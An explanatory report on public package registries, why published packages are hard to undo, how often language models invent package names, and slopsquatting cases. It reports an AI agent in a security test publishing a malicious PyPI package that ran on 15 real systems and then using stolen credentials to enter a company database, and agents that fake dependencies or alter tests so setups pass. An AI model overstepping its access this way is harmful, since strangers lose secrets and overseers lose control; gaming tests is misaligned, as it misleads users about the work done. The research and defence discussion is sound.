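# Packages that AI agents publish to public registries, and why they are hard to undo

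## Public package registries and why a publication is hard to take back

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 security test in which Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic had believed the test was cut off from the internet. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

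A public registry, such as Python's PyPI, is a shared online store from which other people's computers download software. A package is a named, versioned bundle of code on a registry, and each published version is a release. Programmers seldom write all the code a program needs. They name the packages they want, and a package manager (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript, gem or Bundler for Ruby) downloads them from a registry, along with any other packages they depend on. JavaScript's registry is also called npm. Ruby's is RubyGems, and its packages are called gems. Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry hold container images, which bundle a program with most of the operating system it runs on.

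A language model that writes code may recommend or import a package that does not exist on the registry, a mistake known as package hallucination. Almost anyone can register an unclaimed name, so a stranger can take one that models tend to invent and wait for people to follow the models' advice. This is called slopsquatting, after "slop", slang for careless AI output. Models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and using tools. An agent that can run commands on a connected machine may be able to publish a package itself.

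### From an account to a stranger's machine

PyPI's *Common questions* explains that users must verify an email address before they can register a project or upload a file, and that PyPI also requires two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. PyPI rejects a project name if it matches a module in Python's standard library, looks confusingly like an existing project, is on the administrators' list of prohibited names or already belongs to someone. The similarity check helps against misspellings of popular packages, but much less against slopsquatting, because a name invented by an AI model can be sensible and resemble nothing on the registry. No person at PyPI has to approve the code before it goes live.

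To upload anything, the account holder needs a publishing credential, which may be a password, an API token (a long secret string that a program presents in place of a password) or, under a scheme called Trusted Publishing, a short-lived identity issued to a build system. A PyPI token can cover a single project or every project on the account. A fault at RubyGems showed how much power a broad credential gives its holder. For years, a caching error could give one user's key to another person for up to an hour. According to RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), whoever held such a key could publish new versions, remove old ones and add themselves as an owner. RubyGems would have attributed these actions to the rightful holder, because its records identify the credential used, not necessarily the person who used it.

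After the upload, the registry stores the file and adds the release to its index, the catalogue that package managers consult. Copies then start to spread immediately, often automatically. PyPI routes its traffic through a content delivery network, a company's worldwide set of servers that keep copies of files close to the people downloading them. PyPI also offers feeds of new packages and releases that anyone can watch, and it recommends a tool for running a mirror, a full copy of the registry on one's own machines. A separate server called gem.coop, run by former RubyGems maintainers, carries every Ruby package published to RubyGems.org and updates in real time.

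When someone installs a package by name alone, the package manager normally takes the newest stable release. Users can instead pin a dependency to an exact version, so that new releases no longer arrive automatically. Bundler does this by writing the exact version of every gem into a file called Gemfile.lock. In newly created lockfiles, it also records a checksum, a short fingerprint of each file, so that RubyGems users get an error if the contents have changed. Pinning protects well against a bad new release of a package already in use, but not against a hallucinated name, because the first release the user installs is already the bad one, and a lockfile created at that point will pin it.

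Installing a package can run its code immediately because installation often includes building the package. A Python package may come as source code with a script named setup.py, which the package manager has to run just to determine which other packages are needed. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) points out that PyPI therefore lacks this information about its own projects and could not get it without running arbitrary code. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, two popular Python packages. The malware ran on install, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

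Other Python packages come ready-built, and the package manager only unpacks them. Their code runs when a program imports the package, which is the usual next step. OSV's *Malicious code in anthropy (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a package whose code ran on import. In either case, the code normally has the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read anything that user can, including saved passwords and keys.

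The exposure window is the time between a package's publication and when the registry stops serving it. In the Claude Mythos 5 case, it lasted about an hour. Its usual length is an empirical question, but the steps above suggest that even a short window matters, because a package can go from upload to running code without waiting for a person.

### What owners and administrators can undo

Registries use some of the same terms to mean different things, and "yank" is the most confusing of them. On PyPI, yanking marks a release as withdrawn but leaves its files in place. PyPI's *Yanking* explains that installers skip a yanked release unless it is the only one that matches an exact version the user has asked for, and that owners can yank only whole releases, not single files. PEP 592 (2019), a Python Enhancement Proposal, the Python community's format for agreeing technical standards, introduced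 yanking for broken releases because deleting them would have broken installs for careful users who had pinned those versions. Yanking is a sensible compromise for a buggy release but a weak remedy for a malicious one, since anyone who pinned the bad version still receives it.

Project owners on PyPI can also delete a file, a release or a whole project. Deletion is permanent, and PyPI's current policy rules out restoration by its administrators "without exception". Administrators did once restore a project by hand. Woodruff and Challande recount that in July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project without realising that this would also remove all its old releases, and other projects broke as a result.

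Once a project is deleted from PyPI, any other user can register its name. PyPI never accepts a used filename again, even if someone recreates the project, and each filename combines the project name, version number and file type. The new owner therefore cannot replace an old file, but can publish a new version under the old project name. This matters particularly for slopsquatting, because models that recommended the name will presumably keep recommending it after the original owner deletes the package. Only PyPI's administrators can prevent the name from being reused, by prohibiting it.

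A milder option is for administrators to quarantine a project or release. Nobody can install it and its maintainers cannot change it until an administrator has reviewed it. Quarantine is the only step on PyPI that stops all new installs and that administrators can reverse if the suspicion proves wrong.

Whether package owners should be able to delete releases at all is still disputed. Woodruff and Challande proposed that PyPI allow deletion only within 72 hours of upload, with an exception for pre-releases. They argued partly that deletions break things for users. When PySimpleGUI changed its licence in June 2024 and deleted nearly all its earlier releases, users had been downloading it about 25,000 times a day. They also argued that someone who has published malware can delete it, leaving investigators with no sample to study and no easy way to tell an attacker from a maintainer tidying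 up. The proposal would still have let an owner delete a recent mistake, which is the case that matters most for a package an agent should never have published. Its supporters withdrew it in September 2025 because PyPI's usage policy did not belong in that kind of document, so the withdrawal did not settle whether deletion should be restricted.

PyPI is unusually lenient about deletion. Of the 13 registries that Woodruff and Challande compared in 2024, nine restricted or forbade deletion by users, and only PyPI and Lua's registry offered both deletion and yanking.

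JavaScript's registry, npm, is among the strict ones. Under npm's *Unpublish Policy*, an owner can withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package on the registry depends on it. After that, the package must have no dependents, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and a single owner. Unpublishing cannot be undone. The same name and version can never be used again, and an owner who has withdrawn every version must wait 24 hours before publishing under that name. If a package fails the conditions, its owner can only deprecate it, which warns people but still lets them download it. The rule about dependents also lets a stranger block a deletion by publishing a package that depends on the one the owner wants to remove. At the end of 2023, a package called "everything" blocked deletions across npm by listing every public package as a dependency.

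On RubyGems, yanking a release removes it from the index and, since April 2015, also deletes the file, according to RubyGems' guide to removing a gem. The version number cannot be reused after a yank, which RubyGems' *Versioning and compatibility* calls the one hard rule about version numbers. Once all of a gem's versions have been yanked, though, someone else can take its name.

It is less clear how long the owner of a Ruby gem can yank a release. In *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted*, a maintainer writing as rubyFeedback (April 2024) complained about an error message to that effect. A member of the RubyGems team replied that the limit was deliberate, because removing old gems breaks other people's work. A draft of RubyGems' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) went further and barred owners from deleting gems on their own, while letting staff delete a dangerous gem without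 notice. Yet the July 2026 advisory still lists yanking among the things that someone with an owner's key can do. Most likely, owners can yank recent releases themselves and have to ask for help with older ones, though the 30-day limit may have changed since 2024.

### Movable tags and fixed digests

Container registries work differently because an image has two kinds of name, a tag and a digest. A tag is a label such as "latest" or "2.1" that the owner can, by default, move to another image at any time. Two people who download the same tag a day apart may therefore get different software without any warning. A digest is a long string computed from a small file in the registry that lists a fingerprint of every layer of the image. Changing one byte in any layer changes the digest, so a download by digest either yields exactly the image the user meant or fails.

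Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry both let owners delete what they have published and then push a different image under the old tag. A deleted image's digest can't be reassigned to a different image, because only identical contents produce the same digest. GitHub lets owners restore a deleted package within 30 days if nobody has reused its name. Owners must contact GitHub support to delete a public version with more than 5,000 downloads. Deleting a tag or an image does not remove the copies that machines have already downloaded.

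Ordinary package registries treat a published version more like a digest than a movable tag. RubyGems rejects an upload of a gem version that already exists. On PyPI, nobody could replace a file, but until July 2026 an owner, or a thief with the owner's token, could add a new file to a release that was years old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced the end of this. PyPI's staff found that the change would inconvenience few people, since only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a file for the newest version of Python more than two weeks after a release. They knew of no attack that had used the gap, but the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromise had revived discussion of it. PyPI traced that compromise to a "mutable reference". The two projects' build systems referred to an outside tool, the security scanner Trivy, in a way that could later point to different code,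 as a movable tag can.

### What removal leaves in place

Side effects are an old worry in AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues asked how to stop a robot from knocking over a vase while moving a box. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an agent for actions that make earlier states of the world unreachable. This early work used thought experiments and toy grid worlds.

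A registry can undo part of the damage from a published package by removing it. The listing disappears, the index stops offering the package, and new installs from that registry fail. Hardly any publication would be irreversible if "irreversible" meant only that a listing could never come down.

A registry cannot delete the copies that others have already made. RubyGems says that several hundred services receive a notice whenever someone publishes a gem, and it advises anyone who has accidentally uploaded a password to change it immediately, even if they yanked the gem promptly. An older help text for the yank command, in Ruby's source code, warns that several automatic downloads follow a publication. Mirrors may or may not delete their copies when the registry does. An image built while the package was available contains it until someone rebuilds the image.

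The effects of code that has already run are even harder to undo. Removing a package from PyPI does not uninstall it from anyone's computer or reverse what it did there. The computer's owner would have to find out about the package and then work out what it changed.

Stolen secrets are the hardest part to undo. Cancelling a stolen key prevents further use of it, but the thief still knows whatever it already gave access to. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials from one of the 15 systems to get into a security company's database, and removing the package did not affect that access. Cancelling the key may not end the intrusion either. RubyGems warned in its advisory that if an intruder had added an owner to a gem, that owner would remain after the stolen key was cancelled, so it asked every affected user to check the list of owners by hand.

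Publishing a package is irreversible in the fairly narrow sense that neither the publisher nor the registry can put things back as they were by withdrawing it. Other people can often repair much of the harm if they learn of it, but they have to do the work themselves.

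## How often language models invent package names

Slopsquatting is worth attempting only if models invent package names often enough. Published estimates range from under 4% of recommended packages to over 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences between models, but some comes from how researchers count invented names.

### Why the names sound right

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for why models produce plausible falsehoods. A model learns spelling easily because its training text is full of spelling patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only guess. For arbitrary facts like this, the paper proves that a newly trained model's error rate should, roughly, be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of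 birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit doubt, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by always guessing.

Kalai and colleagues' argument applies fairly well to package names, though they do not discuss packages. Package names follow conventions, such as a framework's name followed by a word for the job, and a model can learn those conventions. Whether anyone has published a package under a particular name is more like a birthday, which a model can't work out from a pattern. Models should therefore be good at composing names and worse at knowing which ones exist. Park describes roughly this behavior in *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro. Models spliced familiar word parts into names that suited the task,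 and did so most when the task called for new or obscure libraries.

In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, a programmer who wants the OpenCV image library installs "opencv-python" but writes "import cv2". Tutorials often mention only one of these names, or an informal third, so a model trained on them can easily put the wrong name in an install command.

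### The 2024 baseline

Most later studies compare their results with those of Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), whose paper *We Have a Package for You!* appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models: three commercial ones from OpenAI and 13 open ones, which anyone can download and run. Half of the programming tasks were questions from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models wrote code in both Python and JavaScript, and two in Python only, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

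Code alone does not show which packages it needs, because of the import problem above, so Spracklen and colleagues collected names in three ways. They took names from any install commands in the answer, showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and repeated the original task and asked which packages would be useful. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from a list of every package on PyPI or npm as of 10 January 2024.

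On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% for Python. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, had the highest, at 26% for Python and 36% for JavaScript. In total, the models invented 205,474 distinct names.

The paper's other headline figure, 19.7%, is the share of package recommendations that were invented, counting repeats (440,445 out of 2.23 million), so it does not mean that a fifth of AI-written programs contain an invented package. Some secondary accounts get this wrong. United Nations University's *The Invisible Threat in Your Code Editor*, for example, describes the 2.23 million as code samples, although the study had only 576,000 of those. The figure is also weighted heavily towards the open models, which made up 13 of the 16.

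Two features of the method probably raised the rates. First, the follow-up questions told the model to begin its reply with a package name, or let it decline only if there was no code, so a model that was unsure had little choice but to guess. Second, a plain comparison with PyPI's list treats modules in Python's standard library as invented, because they come with the language and are not on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that this mistake would have added up to 9.4 percentage points to the Python rates in their own tests. Spracklen and colleagues describe no correction for it. They call their rates a lower bound because an invented name that somebody had already registered would count as real, but it is hard to be sure of this when there are errors in both directions.

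The paper also found that few of the invented names were typing errors. Only 13.4% of the Python ones were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half were at least six characters away. Packages that no longer existed accounted for 0.17%. Confusion between languages was a more common cause, since 8.7% of the invented Python names were real packages on npm.

### Why the same name comes back

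An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it recurs. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again.

A model picks its words by sampling from a range of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Spracklen and colleagues found that high temperatures greatly increased the rate of invented names, but restricting the sampling in several ways also raised it slightly. Those restrictions should have eliminated invented names if they were accidents of sampling. For many of these prompts, the invented name seems to be the model's most likely answer, so it appears each time.

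The 43% recurrence rate may overstate how often ordinary users would see the same invented name. In the main experiment, the models answered the package questions at a temperature of 0.01, which makes replies nearly identical from run to run. If the repetition test used the same setting, the low temperature explains some of the recurrence. Different users also rarely type exactly the same prompt.

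Different models invented the same name much less often. In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output. But the names that several models share are far more useful to an attacker, and they appear very often in newer data.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 answers in April 2026. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions, which still circulate. The earlier versions gave rates of invented names of 4.62% to 6.10% and listed 127 names that all five models had invented.

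The corrections, which lowered the rates by about a fifth, came from a stricter test of what counts as an invented name. Churilov checked each name against the live registries using two methods, repeated the checks at least 12 hours later, and accepted the name as missing only if all the checks agreed. A package that someone created after the model had answered still counted as invented. The largest correction for every model came from no longer counting correct import statements whose module name differs from the package name.

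| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refusals or answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The middle columns rank the models differently. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package but the lowest rate per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Rates per answer are lower for every model because many answers name no package. Every model invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov can only speculate about why.

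DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed, at least among the strongest models. Churilov also concludes that the best models have hardly improved since 2024. That is less certain, because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements and asked no follow-up questions. The difference may not matter much for Python, since GPT-4 Turbo's rate in the 2024 study was 3.77% when counting install commands alone, close to its overall rate. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the 2026 rates too low.

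The corrected list of names that all five models invented has 104 entries, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study, but they account for about 42% of the times the five models mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). Most invented names are one-offs, as in 2024. Anyone who registered one of the 104 shared names could reach users of several companies' models at once.

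Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent some of the same package names. The companies train on much the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by the wrong name, and the models apply naming conventions where they don't hold. For example, one JavaScript framework ships some modules only inside its main package but gives them names that look like separate packages. If this is right, a company that improves its own training can do little to protect other companies' users from the shared names.

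Outsiders can register only some of the 104 names. Churilov sent the earlier list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages. PyPI reported that its rules allowed 41 of the Python names to be registered, and Socket found 12 candidates on npm, for the total of 53 in the earlier versions. The 12 npm names are still on the corrected list. PyPI did not say which 41 Python names it meant, so nobody outside PyPI can tell how many of the remaining 88 are available. Within about six months, roughly 1% of all the invented names in the study had been registered.

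### Smaller models and leading questions

Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models, of the kind people run on their own computers, and found far higher corrected rates than the replication found for its five strong models. With ordinary settings, 24.7% of the Python packages and 38.2% of the Ruby packages they recommended did not exist. The worst rate was 63.1%, for a very small model recommending Rust packages. Within each family of models, larger versions had lower rates. In one family, the rate fell from 47.9% for the smaller version to 27.6% for the larger one.

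The wording of the request can matter as much as the model. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into the prompts, between 80.9% and 95.2% of the Ruby recommendations were hallucinated. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found the same pattern in locally run models, with rates of 0 to 10% on routine Python tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts written to provoke hallucinations. A single rate for "language models" is therefore not very informative. A strong model asked for an ordinary web application will rarely invent a package, while a small model asked to use a library that does not exist probably will.

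### From one package to a whole project

A rate of 4% or 5% per package sounds small, but a project usually has several dependencies. If each suggested package has a probability p of being invented, and a project has n of them, then the chance that at least one is invented is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 4.77%, a project with ten suggested packages has about a 39% chance of including at least one invented name. The chance that all ten exist is 0.9523^10, or about 61%.

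The calculation assumes that the ten suggestions are independent and equally risky, which is almost certainly wrong. Park's models mostly made no mistakes on a task, but made two to four on a task that combined several new libraries. If half of all projects used only well-known packages and carried no risk, and the other half had a rate of 9.54% per package, the average rate would still be 4.77%. Each risky project would have a 63% chance of including at least one invented package, but the chance for a randomly chosen project would drop to about 32%. If each project's packages were either all invented or all real, that chance would be just 4.77%. The 39% estimate is therefore probably too high for a typical project and too low for one built on obscure libraries.

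None of these figures is the chance of installing malware. As long as nobody has registered the invented name, the installation simply fails.

### Changing the model

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. Retrieval searched a database of popular packages and added the five closest matches to the prompt. Self-refinement asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, and had it try again, up to five times, if it answered that one was not. Fine-tuning trained the model further on its own earlier answers with the invented names removed. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist, and its last column shows how fine-tuning changed the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval, a standard coding test.

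| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three | Coding score before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% | 19.6% → 16.4% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented names the most by far, but it also halved DeepSeek's coding score. Self-refinement did little for CodeLlama because that model labelled most names valid when asked. The other three models given this test, including DeepSeek, distinguished real names from ones they had invented more than 75% of the time. Their ability to recognise their own mistakes fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which producing a valid answer is harder than judging one.

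Later work has reduced the loss of coding ability. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) also retrain the model on its own output, but their training makes invented names less likely and real ones more likely while keeping the rest of each answer close to the original model's. Whenever a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it so that training can continue. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, while the average coding score rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. On a larger one, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13% and the coding score from 77.4% to 73.2%. These results are impressive, but the test was narrow, because training started from 20 prompts chosen for producing many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were new variants of the same 20.

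Other methods leave the model unchanged. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring the model's output as it is generated. Djire and colleagues compared seven such defences on their eight small models. Retrieval did best overall, cutting the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but it raised the rate for JavaScript in seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm search index or their search setup was the cause. Always choosing the most likely next word lowered the average modestly, to 25.6%, and needs no extra computation.

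### Agents that can look names up

An agent with internet access can search for a package or query the registry before it writes the name, so it does not have to rely on memory. Park gave 100 web-development tasks to plain models, then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, did best but still made mistakes. It once listed two JavaScript tools as Python packages, presumably because they often appeared in material about the same subject.

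Park's test is too small to support a precise figure. It also used the tasks on which the plain models had done worst, which makes the agents look better by comparison, since some of those bad results were bad luck and would have improved on a second try anyway. Some tasks made the agents look worse, however, because their prompts included instructions to use libraries that do not exist and gave release dates for them. An agent that followed such an instruction had not really invented the name, though it should have noticed that the library was missing.

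Agents also don't always use the search tools they have. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), which studied the names of code repositories instead of packages, found that the agent Cursor CLI gave the right name 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first. It skipped the search in 32% of runs, and in those runs it gave an invented name 99.1% of the time.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately get, for example because it was on a private server and they had no password. They could make the software's tests pass only by writing a replacement for the package or changing the tests. SetupX, a setup system, has reported success in cases where the tests passed because of a fabricated dependency. A replacement that stays on the agent's own machine does not harm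 strangers, but it can lead the user to believe that the real package is installed.

### When the invented name exists

An agent can look up a package name on the registry to see whether anyone has registered it. If nobody has, the installation would have failed anyway, so the check mainly helps by keeping the invented name out of the project's files, where it could go unnoticed until somebody registered it. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check offers no protection, because the lookup succeeds, the package installs, and the attacker's code runs. Park warns that the check can even make matters worse, since a developer who has found the package on the registry will feel safer installing it.

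Other defences that treat the registry as the source of truth have the same weakness. Spracklen and colleagues rejected filtering a model's output through a list of all existing packages, because an attacker can add a name to that list by publishing a package. If an attacker registers an invented name before retraining starts, the method in *LLM Ghostbusters* will label it as real and reinforce it. These registrations can also lower the measured rate of hallucination, because any later study that does not check when each package first appeared will count them as real packages.

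Checking whether a package is trustworthy would be more useful than checking only whether it exists. Raj and Sahu follow their existence check with a classifier that looks at ten features of the package's name and its PyPI record. With both checks in place, 76% of runs on their 300 prompts produced code without hallucinated packages. Spracklen and colleagues think a list of known good packages, based on popularity for instance, would work better than a list of everything on the registry, though they call it blunt and note that someone would have to keep updating it. Such a list would also exclude legitimate new packages, which at first have no more users or history than an attacker's.

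## Slopsquatting: who registers the invented names

Security researchers and at least one attacker have registered invented package names. In the Claude Mythos 5 case, the agent itself registered a name that was missing from PyPI. The researchers' registrations are the best documented. There is much less evidence that attackers have gained anything, and the biggest campaign labeled slopsquatting, on npm in August 2026, was almost certainly a different kind of attack.

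### Where the idea and the word came from

Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described the attack in June 2023 in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* and called the technique "AI package hallucination". Lanyado asked ChatGPT common programming questions from Stack Overflow. ChatGPT recommended at least one nonexistent package for more than 80 of 227 Python questions and more than 40 of 201 JavaScript questions. Lanyado then published a test package on npm under one of the invented names, and ChatGPT recommended it to a simulated second user.

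The name "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Papers including *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credit Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, with coining it, and Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, with spreading it on Mastodon.

Claburn, who covered the new word for the news site The Register that month, called slopsquatting a form of typosquatting. Both attacks rely on someone asking the registry for the wrong name, but in slopsquatting the name comes from a model rather than a typing mistake. A typosquatter registers a name close to that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. In 2017, for example, an attacker published "crossenv" to catch people looking for "cross-env", as Durnas recounts in *What is Slopsquatting?* In dependency confusion, which Churilov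 traces to a 2021 disclosure by the researcher Alex Birsan, the attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private package, so that a badly configured package manager fetches the public one instead.

These attacks are hard to tell apart using a registry's records, because the records don't show why anyone requested a package. People also request missing packages for innocent reasons. Larson told Claburn that people often confuse a package's name with the name of the module inside it. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and finding that they said to run a package nobody had published. To attribute an install to slopsquatting, an investigator therefore needs evidence that the name came from a model, and hardly any of the public cases include it.

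### Two harmless registrations

After moving to Lasso Security, Lanyado noticed that models kept telling people to install a Python package called "huggingface-cli". The real tool, for the AI-model-sharing site Hugging Face, comes in a package named "huggingface_hub". In December 2023 Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name. He also published one under a nonsense name, to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 for about the same period and cautions that the cause of the downloads is unclear.

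Either number is large for an empty package. The nonsense name helps to rule out scanners that download everything, but it can't rule out people who guessed the name, which would have been easy because the genuine tool is also called "huggingface-cli". Other people may have copied the command from a document. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) found it in Alibaba's installation instructions for a research project, GraphTranslator. Anyone who followed those instructions got Lanyado's package without consulting a model, and an automated build that followed them could have downloaded it many times. Models probably caused a good share of the downloads, since they recommended the command so often, but nobody knows how large.

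The second case has a clearer origin and far fewer downloads. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering "react-codeshift" on npm on 14 January 2026 for the security company Aikido. The name blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single change to a GitHub repository in October 2025, which added 47 "agent skills" written by a language model. Agent skills are text files containing instructions for an agent to do a particular job. At least two of these included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step.

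By the time Eriksen registered the name, 237 repositories contained it. Most were direct copies of the original, and about 100 of those had kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was major.

The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 in total over the next five days. According to Eriksen, a package that nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but 12 downloads is a small sample, and the count does not distinguish an agent from a person who pasted the command into a terminal.

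The case shows how an invented name can spread. Once the name was in a skill file, any agent that followed the file would request that package, even if the agent's model would never have invented the name. A better model is only a partial defence, because it would have to check the names in its instructions as well as those it generates itself.

### Malware under names that models suggest

Churilov's 2026 replication provides the strongest evidence linking models' suggestions to malware. At least 23 of the package names that the five models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. Attackers had used these names before the models suggested them, and may have been counting on misspellings or private package names. In one further case, somebody published malware under an invented name after the models had produced it. That timing fits slopsquatting, but it does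 not show whether the attacker had models in mind or whether any model led someone to install the package.

A much larger candidate is PhantomRaven, an npm campaign that Koi Security named and described in October 2025. The company counted 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. Many had the name of a real package with the beginning missing, such as "unused-imports" for "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". Koi Security concluded that the attacker had chosen names that AI assistants would suggest, and that victims had installed the packages on an assistant's advice. It pointed to other published packages that listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies. This is good evidence that developers used the packages, but they could have found the names elsewhere, and the report gives no example of an assistant recommending one.

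People could easily have made the same mistake without AI. Misal and Raj (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages from the same campaign. They also call the naming slopsquatting, but think some names were chosen in the hope that developers would leave off a prefix. Two other packages imitated Storylane's private packages, which looks more like dependency confusion.

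It is unclear whether PhantomRaven was malicious. After Misal and Raj published their findings, the packages' author contacted them, denied any malicious intent and said the aim had been to show organisations that they were vulnerable, possibly in return for a bug bounty. The packages collected email addresses and details of people's machines and build systems. Koi Security had said they also stole access tokens, but Misal and Raj found no sign that any secrets had been taken. They softened their wording but still objected that the packages gathered far more than a test required, came from more than 50 throwaway accounts and were never labelled as research. If the author's account is true, PhantomRaven was closer to Lanyado's experiment than to a theft, though it was much more intrusive and lacked the disclosure.

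Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, found that "unused-imports" was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Some may have come from AI recommendations, but Durnas notes that others could have come from old documentation or from projects that already depended on the package. Durnas also concedes that nobody can prove what the attackers intended by the names.

A model can also recommend malware without inventing a package name. Feross Aboukhadijeh, the head of Socket, told Claburn that in January 2025 Google's AI-written search summaries had suggested "@async-mutex/mutex", a malicious npm package that imitated the real "async-mutex". This is the clearest public example of an AI system recommending a malicious package by name, but the attack was ordinary typosquatting because the package already existed. Claburn's article does not mention any victims.

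### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reported that someone had flooded npm with malware over 48 hours. The text was less certain about the names than the headline, saying they "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) repeated the sentence and attributed it to OpenSourceMalware researcher Paul McCarty. OpenSourceMalware offered no evidence that a model had ever suggested any of the names.

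Other companies counted the packages differently. OpenSourceMalware was tracking 788, while Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* puts the total at 846. Sonatype thought the attacker was generating names automatically by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words, and did not call the campaign slopsquatting.

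CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, counted 993 packages and found that their names copied the private package names of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. It could tie 850 of them to the bank by their prefixes alone. Nearly all the rest were generic banking terms, and only seven had no apparent link to the bank or banking. Some names contained the paths of internal services, which an outsider could hardly have guessed, so CloudSEK concluded that the attacker was working from a real inventory of the bank's systems. OSV's public malware record *MAL-2026-12847* (2026) covers a package called "bigops-tinkoff-telephony-mock".

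The malware itself is even stronger evidence. CloudSEK found that it contacted the attacker's servers only after checking that it could reach T-Bank's internal software repository. OpenSourceMalware had noticed the repository's address in the code but thought it might be a connectivity test or a decoy.

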